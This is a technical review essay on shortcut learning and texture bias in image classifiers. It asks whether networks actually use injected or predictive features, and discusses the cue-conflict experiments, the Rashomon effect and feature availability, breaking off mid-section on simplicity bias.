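# Do Neural Networks Use the Features They Are Given? Texture Bias and the Tests for Feature Use

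## What it means for a network to be given a feature and to use it

Neural networks that classify images are trained on labelled pictures. The training procedure adjusts a network's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels, but it doesn't specify which features of the pictures the network should use. A feature is a property of a picture, such as an object's outline, its surface pattern, or a mark in one corner. In most collections of pictures, several features go with the same label, so a network can get the right answers by using different features. Researchers have to test the network to find out which ones it uses.

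*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a team trains a network to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Cancer is much more common in the centre's images, which also have a small timestamp in the top-left corner. The network could learn to answer "cancer" whenever there is a timestamp, or it could use only the medical signs, as a doctor does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a real pneumonia classifier, which did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

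An image classifier computes a score for each possible label from a picture's pixel values and outputs the label with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the picture so that a local pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses to detect larger patterns. Many of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose most common version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories.

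Researchers usually measure success by test accuracy. They split the available pictures at random, train the network on one part, and report the share of the other part that it labels correctly. This can reveal that a network has only memorised its training pictures, but not that it relies on the timestamp instead of the tumour, because the test pictures from the cancer centre carry timestamps too. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of the problem in which a network had to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have labelled both the training and the test pictures correctly by using shape, location or the number of white pixels. When the researchers broke the link between location and label, the network's accuracy fell to chance because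 it had learned to use location.

### Why researchers add features on purpose

The timestamp got into the X-ray data by accident. An injected feature is one that an experimenter deliberately adds to the training data and ties to the label, most often to test interpretability methods against a known answer. These methods try to explain a network's output, and many produce a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its supposed contribution. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph, so there is nothing to check the method's map against. A watermark on one class seems to provide the correct answer. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026), the experimenters stamped a watermark on every training image of the digit 6 in a 5,000-image sample of handwritten digits. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a milder version,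 with a translucent watermark over 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs.

Others add features to steer what a network learns. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease finding to real chest X-rays. They then trained a diagnostic network on the real and edited images together, so that it would rely less on other findings that often accompany the added one. Some researchers want to study learning itself. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, which let them set exactly how closely each property correlated with the label.

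In that last kind of work, it is an open question whether the network uses the feature. Treating the feature as an answer key for saliency maps means assuming that the network does use it. A map that leaves the watermark blank is wrong if the network uses the watermark but correct if it doesn't.

### Predictive, available, encoded, used

People run four different claims about a feature together, often under the single phrase "the network learned it".

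A feature is predictive if someone who saw only that feature could guess the label better than chance. Predictivity is a property of the data, so one can measure it without training a model. For a two-class problem with labels −1 and +1, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines the predictivity of a feature z as Pr(y = sign(z)), the probability that the feature's sign matches the label y. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect feature scores 1. The dog-and-cat watermark scores 0.8 because the classes are of equal size and guessing "dog" when the watermark is present and "cat" otherwise is right four times in five. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes two ground truths, the features responsible for the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction.

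Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A crisp timestamp in the same corner of every image is probably more available than a faint shadow on a lung, regardless of how well each predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can prefer a less predictive feature when it is available enough. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of availability. Hermann and colleagues control it when they generate the data, for example by making one object larger than another, while *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures, on realistic datasets, how easy a label is for a given network to learn.

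A feature is encoded if it can be read out of the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output. Researchers usually test for this with a decoder, or probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recover the feature from those activations. A probe's success does not show that the network learned the feature, since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network with random weights.

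*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference between encoding information and using it with a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A decoder can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, although neither unit affects the output. In this network, k still affects the output through the middle unit. If the middle unit computed only i + j, k would have no effect on the output, but a decoder could still recover it perfectly from the third unit.

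The same thing happens in networks that nobody built to demonstrate it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A decoder was 85% accurate at predicting from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they erased that information from the activations, BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information, which was also easy to decode, lowered it to 62%. They note that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result concerns only whether BERT uses the information from the layer where it was erased onward.

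A network uses, or relies on, a feature if changing that feature while keeping the rest of the input the same changes the network's output. To test this for the X-ray classifier, Zhou and colleagues propose comparing its predictions on pairs of images, one with the artifact and one without.

Dermatologists have run almost exactly this experiment on a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed the same 130 skin lesions with and without violet surgical ink and ran the classifier on both sets of images. Without ink, it wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles as melanoma. With ink on the same moles, it flagged 58, so the ink caused the increase.

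The definition requires that "the rest of the input stays the same", which is hard to ensure. When Winkler and colleagues cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink, false alarms fell to 3, compared with 17 for skin that had never had ink on it, so cropping must have changed something else that mattered. Generated edits have a similar weakness. Cooke and colleagues found that adding one disease finding to an X-ray also shifted existing classifiers' predictions for other findings, which they interpreted as a sign of shortcuts. But radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images generated to show fluid in the lungs, so a classifier that reports an enlarged heart in those images may be correct.

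### Four rules with the same score

We can reduce the X-ray case to two binary features: x1 is 1 if the image has a timestamp, and x2 is 1 if it shows a tumour. We assume that the two always agree in training, so every image is either (0,0), which is healthy, or (1,1), which is cancer. Exactly four rules get the training data right, because a rule must output 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1) but can output either value on (0,1) and (1,0).

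| Rule | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0): timestamp, no tumour | (0,1): tumour, no timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 OR x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules score 100% in training and on any test set drawn from the same source, however large. They give different answers only on inputs where the features differ, and telling all four apart requires both (1,0) and (0,1). On (1,0) alone, "x1" gives the same answer as "x1 OR x2", and "x2" the same as "x1 AND x2". The differences matter for patients because "x1" misses every tumour that appears without a timestamp, while "x1 OR x2" catches every tumour but raises a false alarm for every healthy patient who visits the cancer centre.

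The table also shows why one intervention may not be enough. Under "x1 OR x2", erasing the timestamp from a (1,1) image leaves the output at 1 because the tumour suffices, and an experimenter might conclude that the timestamp is irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues point out that tests which delete one feature at a time go wrong on OR rules in this way. But adding a timestamp to a healthy (0,0) image switches the output of the same rule to "cancer". A feature is in use if changing it changes the output on some input, so finding no effect on one kind of input does not rule out use.

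The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of features. If k binary features always agree in training, the data fix the output for only two of the 2^k possible inputs. That leaves 2^(2^k − 2) possible rules, which is 64 for three features and 16,384 for four.

Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. He meant that many different models of the same kind often reach about the same minimum error. For example, he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. For feature use, this means that equally accurate models can use different information, as *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li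 and colleagues, 2023) points out.

This applies to image classifiers as well as to messy tabular data, because photographs are full of redundancy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise in the labels produces the Rashomon effect, and that the effect may be weaker in fields without that noise, such as computer vision, where a picture of a chair always contains a chair. But the four rules above tie without any noise, because the features are redundant.

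Direct evidence also shows that equally accurate image networks can differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same convolutional network on ImageNet 50 times, varying only the random starting weights. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The networks had evidently learned different rules, though accuracy on pixelated images does not identify which features the rules involve. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared saliency maps between networks in sets of 100, and warn that disagreement between maps is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

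### The assumption as an argument

Experiments with injected features often rest on an inference that their reports leave unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. In the training data, the injected feature predicts the label.
2. The trained network is highly accurate.
3. Therefore the network uses the injected feature.

The conclusion does not follow, because if x1 is the injected feature, a network that has learned the rule "x2" satisfies both premises without using x1. This can happen whenever there is an alternative feature, meaning any other property of the input that also predicts the label. Zhang and colleagues, who identify this assumption behind a number of tests of saliency methods, trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using the objects at the edge, without using those in the centre. Zhou and colleagues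 found the same inference in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds, in which the background perfectly predicted the label. Its designers saw high accuracy on backgrounds alone and said that a correct saliency map should highlight only the background. But a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animals alone.

The argument would be sound if no rule that ignores the injected feature could reach the observed accuracy. Label reassignment, which randomly changes labels before the feature is injected, is one way to ensure this. Without such a step, high accuracy can even be evidence against use of the feature. In the dog-and-cat data, the watermark alone supports at most 80% accuracy, so a network that scores 95% must rely substantially on the animals, and may rely on them entirely.

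If accuracy only makes it likely that a network uses an injected feature, how likely depends on whether training favours that feature over others that also predict the label. Training does not favour predictive features equally. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted the label equally well, one was always much easier to decode from the trained network than the other. The best-known reason to doubt that the injected feature will be the favoured one comes from 2018, when Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers mostly follow texture when texture and shape disagree.

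## The texture-bias experiments and the assumption they challenge

Before 2018, many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on line sketches, which keep an object's outline but lack its surface texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture with pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin.

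The experiments also included black silhouettes and outline drawings, on which the networks were far less accurate than people. But a network trained on photographs has never seen a silhouette, so it may fail because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it normally makes good use of shape. A picture of a cat with elephant skin looks more like a photograph, and it contains both the cat's shape and the elephant's texture.

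### How the conflict test worked

The experiment used 16 everyday categories, including cat, elephant, car, clock and bottle. For shapes, the researchers collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten per category. For textures, they collected 48 pictures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no distinctive surface, so their textures were pictures crowded with bottles or clocks.

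The researchers tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They replaced any source picture that any of the four misclassified, so that a network could not fail to answer "elephant" for a conflict image merely because it could not recognise elephant skin. This check works better for texture than for shape. Correct answers on the texture pictures show that a network can recognise an elephant from skin alone, but the object photographs contain fur as well as outlines, so correct answers on them do not show that it can recognise a cat from its outline alone.

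The researchers combined pairs of pictures using style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until the activations it produces in an already trained network meet two conditions. Their spatial arrangement must roughly match the one produced by the cat photograph, which preserves the outline. The statistics of which activations occur together, regardless of position, must match those of the elephant skin, which carries over the texture. The researchers made five pictures for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, for a total of 1,280. The analysis excludes the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category, since these had no conflict, and covers the other 1,200.

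People took the same test in a laboratory. Each picture appeared for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to interrupt further visual processing. The participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told participants there was no right or wrong answer. The whole study comprised nine experiments with 97 observers and 48,560 trials, but only ten observers took this version of the conflict test. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 categories, so "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat".

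They then calculated each observer's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A score of 50% means no preference between shape and texture, and a higher score means a preference for shape. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", followed by a species of lemur and a black swan.

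The formula leaves out the many answers that matched neither feature. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith later tested their own copies of three of the networks on the same pictures. They reported shape and texture matches as shares of all answers, so the remainder is the share that matched neither.

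| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |

ResNet-50 gave the shape answer on about one picture in eight and the texture answer on about half. AlexNet's shape bias is almost 15 points lower than in 2018, so the score depends on the particular trained network and test procedure, not just the architecture. The share of "neither" answers also depends on which labels the network may choose from. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) averaged over a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs and found 20% shape and 30% texture answers when they restricted the labels to the test's categories. With all 1,000 labels allowed, the shares fell to 4% and 21%, so the share of answers matching neither feature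 rose from half to three quarters.

Geirhos and colleagues checked their main result in several ways. They found the same preference for texture in three more architectures and in a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection. People told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' preference for texture was less pronounced on conflict pictures made by filling one object's silhouette with another object's texture instead of by style transfer, so these pictures gave the main result its weakest support.

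### Why texture is enough for ImageNet

Training need not teach a network shape if the network can get the labels right without it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how well a network can classify images using only local detail. They modified ResNet-50 to create BagNet, which processes a picture in small square patches. It scores every label for each patch, then averages the scores over all patches. Since averaging discards the positions of the patches, a BagNet cannot take into account how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle.

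BagNets were nevertheless accurate, matching AlexNet with patches of 17 by 17 pixels from pictures 224 pixels wide. The most informative patches were often outside the object. For the tench, a large fish, BagNets often relied on fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. They identified book jackets mainly by their text, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites that had text.

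BagNets show that local patches are highly predictive on ImageNet, but ordinary networks might also use the whole picture, so Brendel and Bethge tested them too. When they scrambled pictures to keep the local texture but destroy the overall layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. Deeper networks combined information over larger distances than VGG-16 did.

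If networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify the images, they should rely on it less when it is uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet. They repainted every ImageNet picture once in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept its label. Texture therefore no longer predicted the label, while the objects' outlines mostly survived.

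They used BagNets to check that the repainting had worked. If local patches were still enough to identify the label, BagNets should do about as well on the new pictures as on the old ones. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. They trained and tested each network on the collection named.

| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
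|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole picture | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

On the repainted images, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 14 points and that of the BagNet with the smallest patches fell by 60, so small patches were no longer enough for high accuracy. Repainting did not remove all local information, though. The BagNets still scored above the 0.5% top-5 accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels, and a patch 33 pixels wide can still contain a piece of contour, such as a beak.

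Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ordinary ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, with no change in architecture. The training and test images were made with different style-transfer methods, so the network could not have gained simply by getting used to the quirks of one method. It also transferred better to ordinary photographs than the standard ResNet-50 did to stylized ones. It reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, while the standard network reached 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet.

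### What causes the preference

The retraining result suggests that the texture bias comes from the training data, but CNNs might still find shape harder to learn than texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, once with shape as the correct label and once with texture. Their cleanest test used large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture, and both come from the same alphabet, so neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter than for the small one.

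Hermann and colleagues then looked for the cause in how ImageNet pictures are prepared for training. A standard step is random cropping, which selects a new random piece of a picture each time the picture is used, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges that piece to full size. A small piece of a dog photograph may contain plenty of fur but no complete outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable guide to the label. When they used a fixed central crop instead, shape bias rose in all four architectures they tried, for instance from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

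Other changes to the training pictures had larger effects in combination. Distorting the colours of some pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%. Adding blur brought it to 30.7%, and adding noise to 36.1%. Larger crops, covering at least 64% of the picture, brought it to 48.7%. Applying the distortions to more pictures and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. ResNet-50 then chose shape more often than texture, although its training included no repainted pictures. Shape answers had grown from 11.7% to 38.3% of the total, and texture answers had fallen from 48.4% to 23.3%, so both changes contributed to the rise.

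The network's first-guess accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog with similar outlines, and a network that gives less weight to fur may confuse them. Relying on texture is therefore partly a sensible response to the ImageNet task.

The training objective mattered less than these changes. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from heavily distorted pictures without using their labels, had a shape bias of 37.0%. When Hermann and colleagues applied the same distortions to ordinary training with labels, shape bias was 40.4%, so the SimCLR result is not good evidence that learning without labels increases shape bias.

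### Shape bias in newer models

Unlike the networks of 2018, which chose among fixed labels, a vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such models the original conflict pictures and asked them to choose among the 16 categories. Of the 19 early models that followed the instructions, 18 favored shape, though far less strongly than people do, with shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4V, at 47.9%. Most of the models also gave "neither" answers less often than ResNet-50, and the lowest rate was 9%.

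The wording of the question also changed the scores. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for prompts that moved the score of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named one of the two categories. A network's preference can therefore change without changing its weights.

Training with language does not guarantee a preference for shape. Many vision-language models take in pictures through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. One version of CLIP had a shape bias of 59.8%, but a version built on the ResNet-50 architecture had a shape bias of only about 21%, much like a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels. When researchers trained the first kind of CLIP further on ImageNet, its shape bias was 32.1%. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that ImageNet training encourages a preference for texture, and it shows that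 later training can undo an earlier preference.

More recent results confirm that the training recipe matters but differ on which recipes favour shape. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50. On the 2018 pictures, adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels, produced the largest shift towards shape. On their own redesigned test, it made no significant difference, while several methods meant to encourage shape did. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the 2018 pictures but 0.49, almost exactly neutral, on the redesigned test. Kim and colleagues criticise the 2018 pictures as hard to recognise and unbalanced. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, made new conflict pictures from a smaller dataset related to ImageNet and again found that standard classifiers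 mostly followed texture. Guiding the training with a language model moved them towards shape.

### From shape to injected features

Object shape in ImageNet lets us test, on a real dataset, the assumption that an accurate network relies on a predictive feature.

1. Shape predicted the label. ResNet-50 reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs after learning from pictures whose textures were uninformative, so what survives repainting, chiefly the outline, says a great deal about the category.
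2. The ordinary ResNet-50 was accurate. Its first guess was right for 76.1% of ImageNet photographs, and its top-5 accuracy was 92.9%.
3. On the assumption, shape should have been driving its answers. In the conflict test, shape decided only 22% of the answers that matched either feature.

An experimenter who judged saliency maps by whether they highlighted shape could have marked a correct map wrong for highlighting a cat's fur. The four rules for the X-ray example already showed that the assumption can fail in principle. The texture experiments show that widely used networks, trained in the standard way on real photographs, can give answers that rarely depend on a feature people find obvious.

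However, a network that prefers texture may still use shape. Suppose a network adds up points for each label. In a conflict picture, elephant skin gives 3 points to "elephant" and a cat's outline gives 2 points to "cat". If every conflict picture has this pattern, texture always wins and the shape bias is 0%. Now suppose the network is given a blurred photograph of a cat, in which the fur gives 2 points to "dog" and only 1 to "cat". The outline adds 2 points to "cat", which wins by 3 to 2. Without the outline, the network would have answered "dog", so it uses shape despite having a shape bias of 0%.

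Gavrikov and colleagues found something similar when they damaged one feature at a time in the conflict pictures. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a vision-language model, had a shape bias of 59.2% on the intact pictures. Adding noise, which damages texture before shape, raised it to as much as 89.5%, and cutting the pictures into shuffled patches lowered it to 8.4%. The model could use either feature, and it relied more on whichever was less damaged.

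How much ordinary recognition depends on shape is therefore a separate question, and researchers still disagree about it. Burgert and colleagues concluded from removal tests that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely more on shape than texture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) matched how much damage each kind of removal did and found that all five CNNs they tested relied more on texture. The conflict test supports the narrower conclusion that a predictive feature need not decide an accurate network's output.

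### When adding a feature improves the results

Some experimenters have better evidence of feature use than high accuracy, because they train one network with the added feature and one without it and find that the first does better. The texture experiments seemed to be a good example. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and repainted pictures, then tested it on photographs degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions. Its mean corruption error (lower is better) was 69.3, compared with 76.7 for the network trained only on ordinary pictures. They attributed the improvement to shape, arguing that noise or snow easily destroys a texture but leaves the outline fairly stable.

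Their own results gave reason for doubt. The network trained only on repainted pictures, whose shape bias had reached 81%, had a corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's. Repainting also both makes the outline more useful relative to the surface and exposes the network to a huge variety of colours and brushstrokes. Either change could make a network more robust.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of shape bias from that of variety in style. They trained a small ResNet on different kinds of pictures from 20 ImageNet categories. Edge maps show white contours on black, which keeps the outline and removes texture without adding variety in style. Stylized edge maps add the styles of paintings to those contours. Another version blended stylized edge maps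 half and half with the original photographs. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs at some stage, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean test pictures.

The table gives their results on 100 conflict pictures and the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption. The 2018 formula converts the two counts into the shape bias.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
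|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but left the network slightly less robust than one trained on photographs alone. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. All four kinds of training that included painted styles improved robustness, regardless of their effect on shape preference. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness, and that the increased shape bias was mostly a by-product.

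The researchers describe the network trained on edge maps as more shape-biased than the one trained on stylized photographs. It did give more shape answers, but its ratio was not higher, because the network trained on stylized photographs gave hardly any texture answers. Their conclusion holds on either measure. On the ratio, edge maps raise shape bias from 22% to 75% without any gain in robustness, and the blended pictures give the best robustness with an intermediate shape bias of 63%. A hundred pictures is a small test, but the researchers found the same pattern with three other architectures. In ResNet-50, for example, accuracy on corrupted pictures was 58.0% after ordinary training, 52.2% with edge maps and 78.2% with stylized photographs.

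The blended pictures come close to an injected feature, since the researchers laid extra contours over each photograph. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose by 14 points, but probably not because the network had learned to recognise objects by the added contours, since plain edge maps also supply contours and did not produce the gain. A network can benefit from pictures that contain a new feature because the pictures are more varied, or because the addition disturbs some other feature. To attribute a gain to the feature itself, the experimenter also needs a network trained on pictures that are altered just as much but do not contain the feature.

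### Which injected features the result applies to

The low shape bias of ResNet-50 can't be used to estimate how often networks ignore injected watermarks. The shapes in ImageNet occur naturally and vary between pictures. A cat's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle, and furniture often hides it. A watermark can look exactly the same in every picture of a class, which probably makes it far more available to a network.

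The same bias could even make networks more likely to use a watermark. A small logo fits inside a single BagNet patch, as do the fingers that the BagNet used to identify the tench. Brendel and Bethge describe a photograph of a miniskirt that both a BagNet and VGG-16 misclassified. The BagNet labelled it a book jacket because of conspicuous lettering. If networks readily learn small, repeated, high-contrast details, they may use an injected logo rather than an equally predictive injected outline.

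Gowda and colleagues report a network that does seem to have learned to use an injected feature. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each class its own colour tint. A standard network trained on the tinted pictures scored 16.45% on their test of shortcut learning, where random guessing would give 10%. Standard training and testing on ordinary CIFAR-10 gave 94.84%. A low score would be expected if the network had learned the tints and very little about the objects.

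How much a network relies on texture also depends on how it is trained, and a modest change in training can shift it. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used stylized pictures to retune only the scale and offset values in its normalisation layers, which adjust the strength of signals between other layers. They left the pattern-detecting filters unchanged, yet shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had evidently already learned something about shape but had been giving it little weight.

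Standard random cropping weakens outlines, and it can also weaken a local mark, such as a logo, if the mark is near the edge of the picture. A square crop that covers half the area of a square picture has sides 71% as long as the picture's, so its top-left corner can lie anywhere up to 29% of the way across and down. A small logo that starts 5% in from the top and left edges survives whole only if the crop starts within 5% of both edges, which happens about 3% of the time when crops are placed at random. The same logo in the centre of the picture would survive every such crop.

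## Before training: predicting which of two features a network will use

Whether a network uses an injected logo depends partly on what else in the pictures predicts the label, so an experimenter should start by listing the alternative features. For photographs of dogs and cats, these include fur, ear shape, body outline, overall colour and the background. Training a network on the pictures before adding the logo shows roughly how well these features together predict the label. If the network classifies 95% of test pictures correctly, the features are enough for at least that accuracy.

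Availability is harder to estimate. Most of what researchers know about it comes from artificial data, where they control which features predict the label and how well.

### Reading features from an untrained network

Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network's random starting weights predict which feature it will favour. They passed pictures through an untrained network, recorded the activations in its upper layers, and trained a decoder to identify the shape, texture or colour from those activations. The decoder was a single linear layer, which can only weight the activations and add them up. If it succeeds, extracting the feature from the untrained network's activations takes little further processing.

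Their Trifeature pictures each show one textured, coloured shape, rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random. The decoder chose among seven shapes, textures or colours, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. Colour was the easiest to decode in both AlexNet and ResNet-50, followed by shape and then texture. They also used Navon pictures, the large letters built from small copies of another letter. Decoding accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet was more than 60% for the large letter and the small letter, compared with 4.3% for chance. It was only about 25% for an untrained ResNet-50, so decodability depends on the network as well as the picture.

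Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on Trifeature pictures in which two features always went together, for example with every triangle red and every trapezoid orange. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was even harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was much easier to decode than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same order, so results from the untrained networks had correctly predicted the favoured feature for both pairs. However, this covers only two pairs, and the experiment measured what the trained networks encoded, not which feature determined their answers.

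The order also differs from the ImageNet result, in which texture usually beat shape. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, since the ImageNet experiments looked at the networks' answers. The pictures also differ, since a Trifeature shape is a clean outline that is always wholly inside the frame. Hermann and Lampinen did not use random cropping, which often cuts off outlines in ImageNet training. Shape and texture also predicted the label equally well in the Trifeature pictures, but ImageNet was not designed to ensure this.

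There is no general ranking of features that an experimenter can look up before injecting one. Networks favour texture with some pictures and training procedures and shape with others. An experimenter who adds outlines to photographs therefore has to measure how available those outlines are, in those photographs, to the network being tested.

### When an easy feature beats a more predictive one

Hermann and Lampinen also tested what happens when the easier feature predicts the label less reliably. They trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone gives any information about the output, so a network must combine them in a hidden layer.

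The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the researchers varied how often the easy feature matched it, from 50% to 100%. They then tested the network on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label. When the easy feature had predicted the label poorly in training, the network used the hard feature, so it could learn the hard feature. But when the easy feature had matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied more on the easy feature. If the two features make their mistakes independently, the hard one is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree, so a network that follows the easy one loses accuracy.

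In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme version. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce networks that compute simple functions. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the classes. On a number line, one cut is enough if one class lies to the left and the other to the right, but classes that alternate in seven bands require six cuts.

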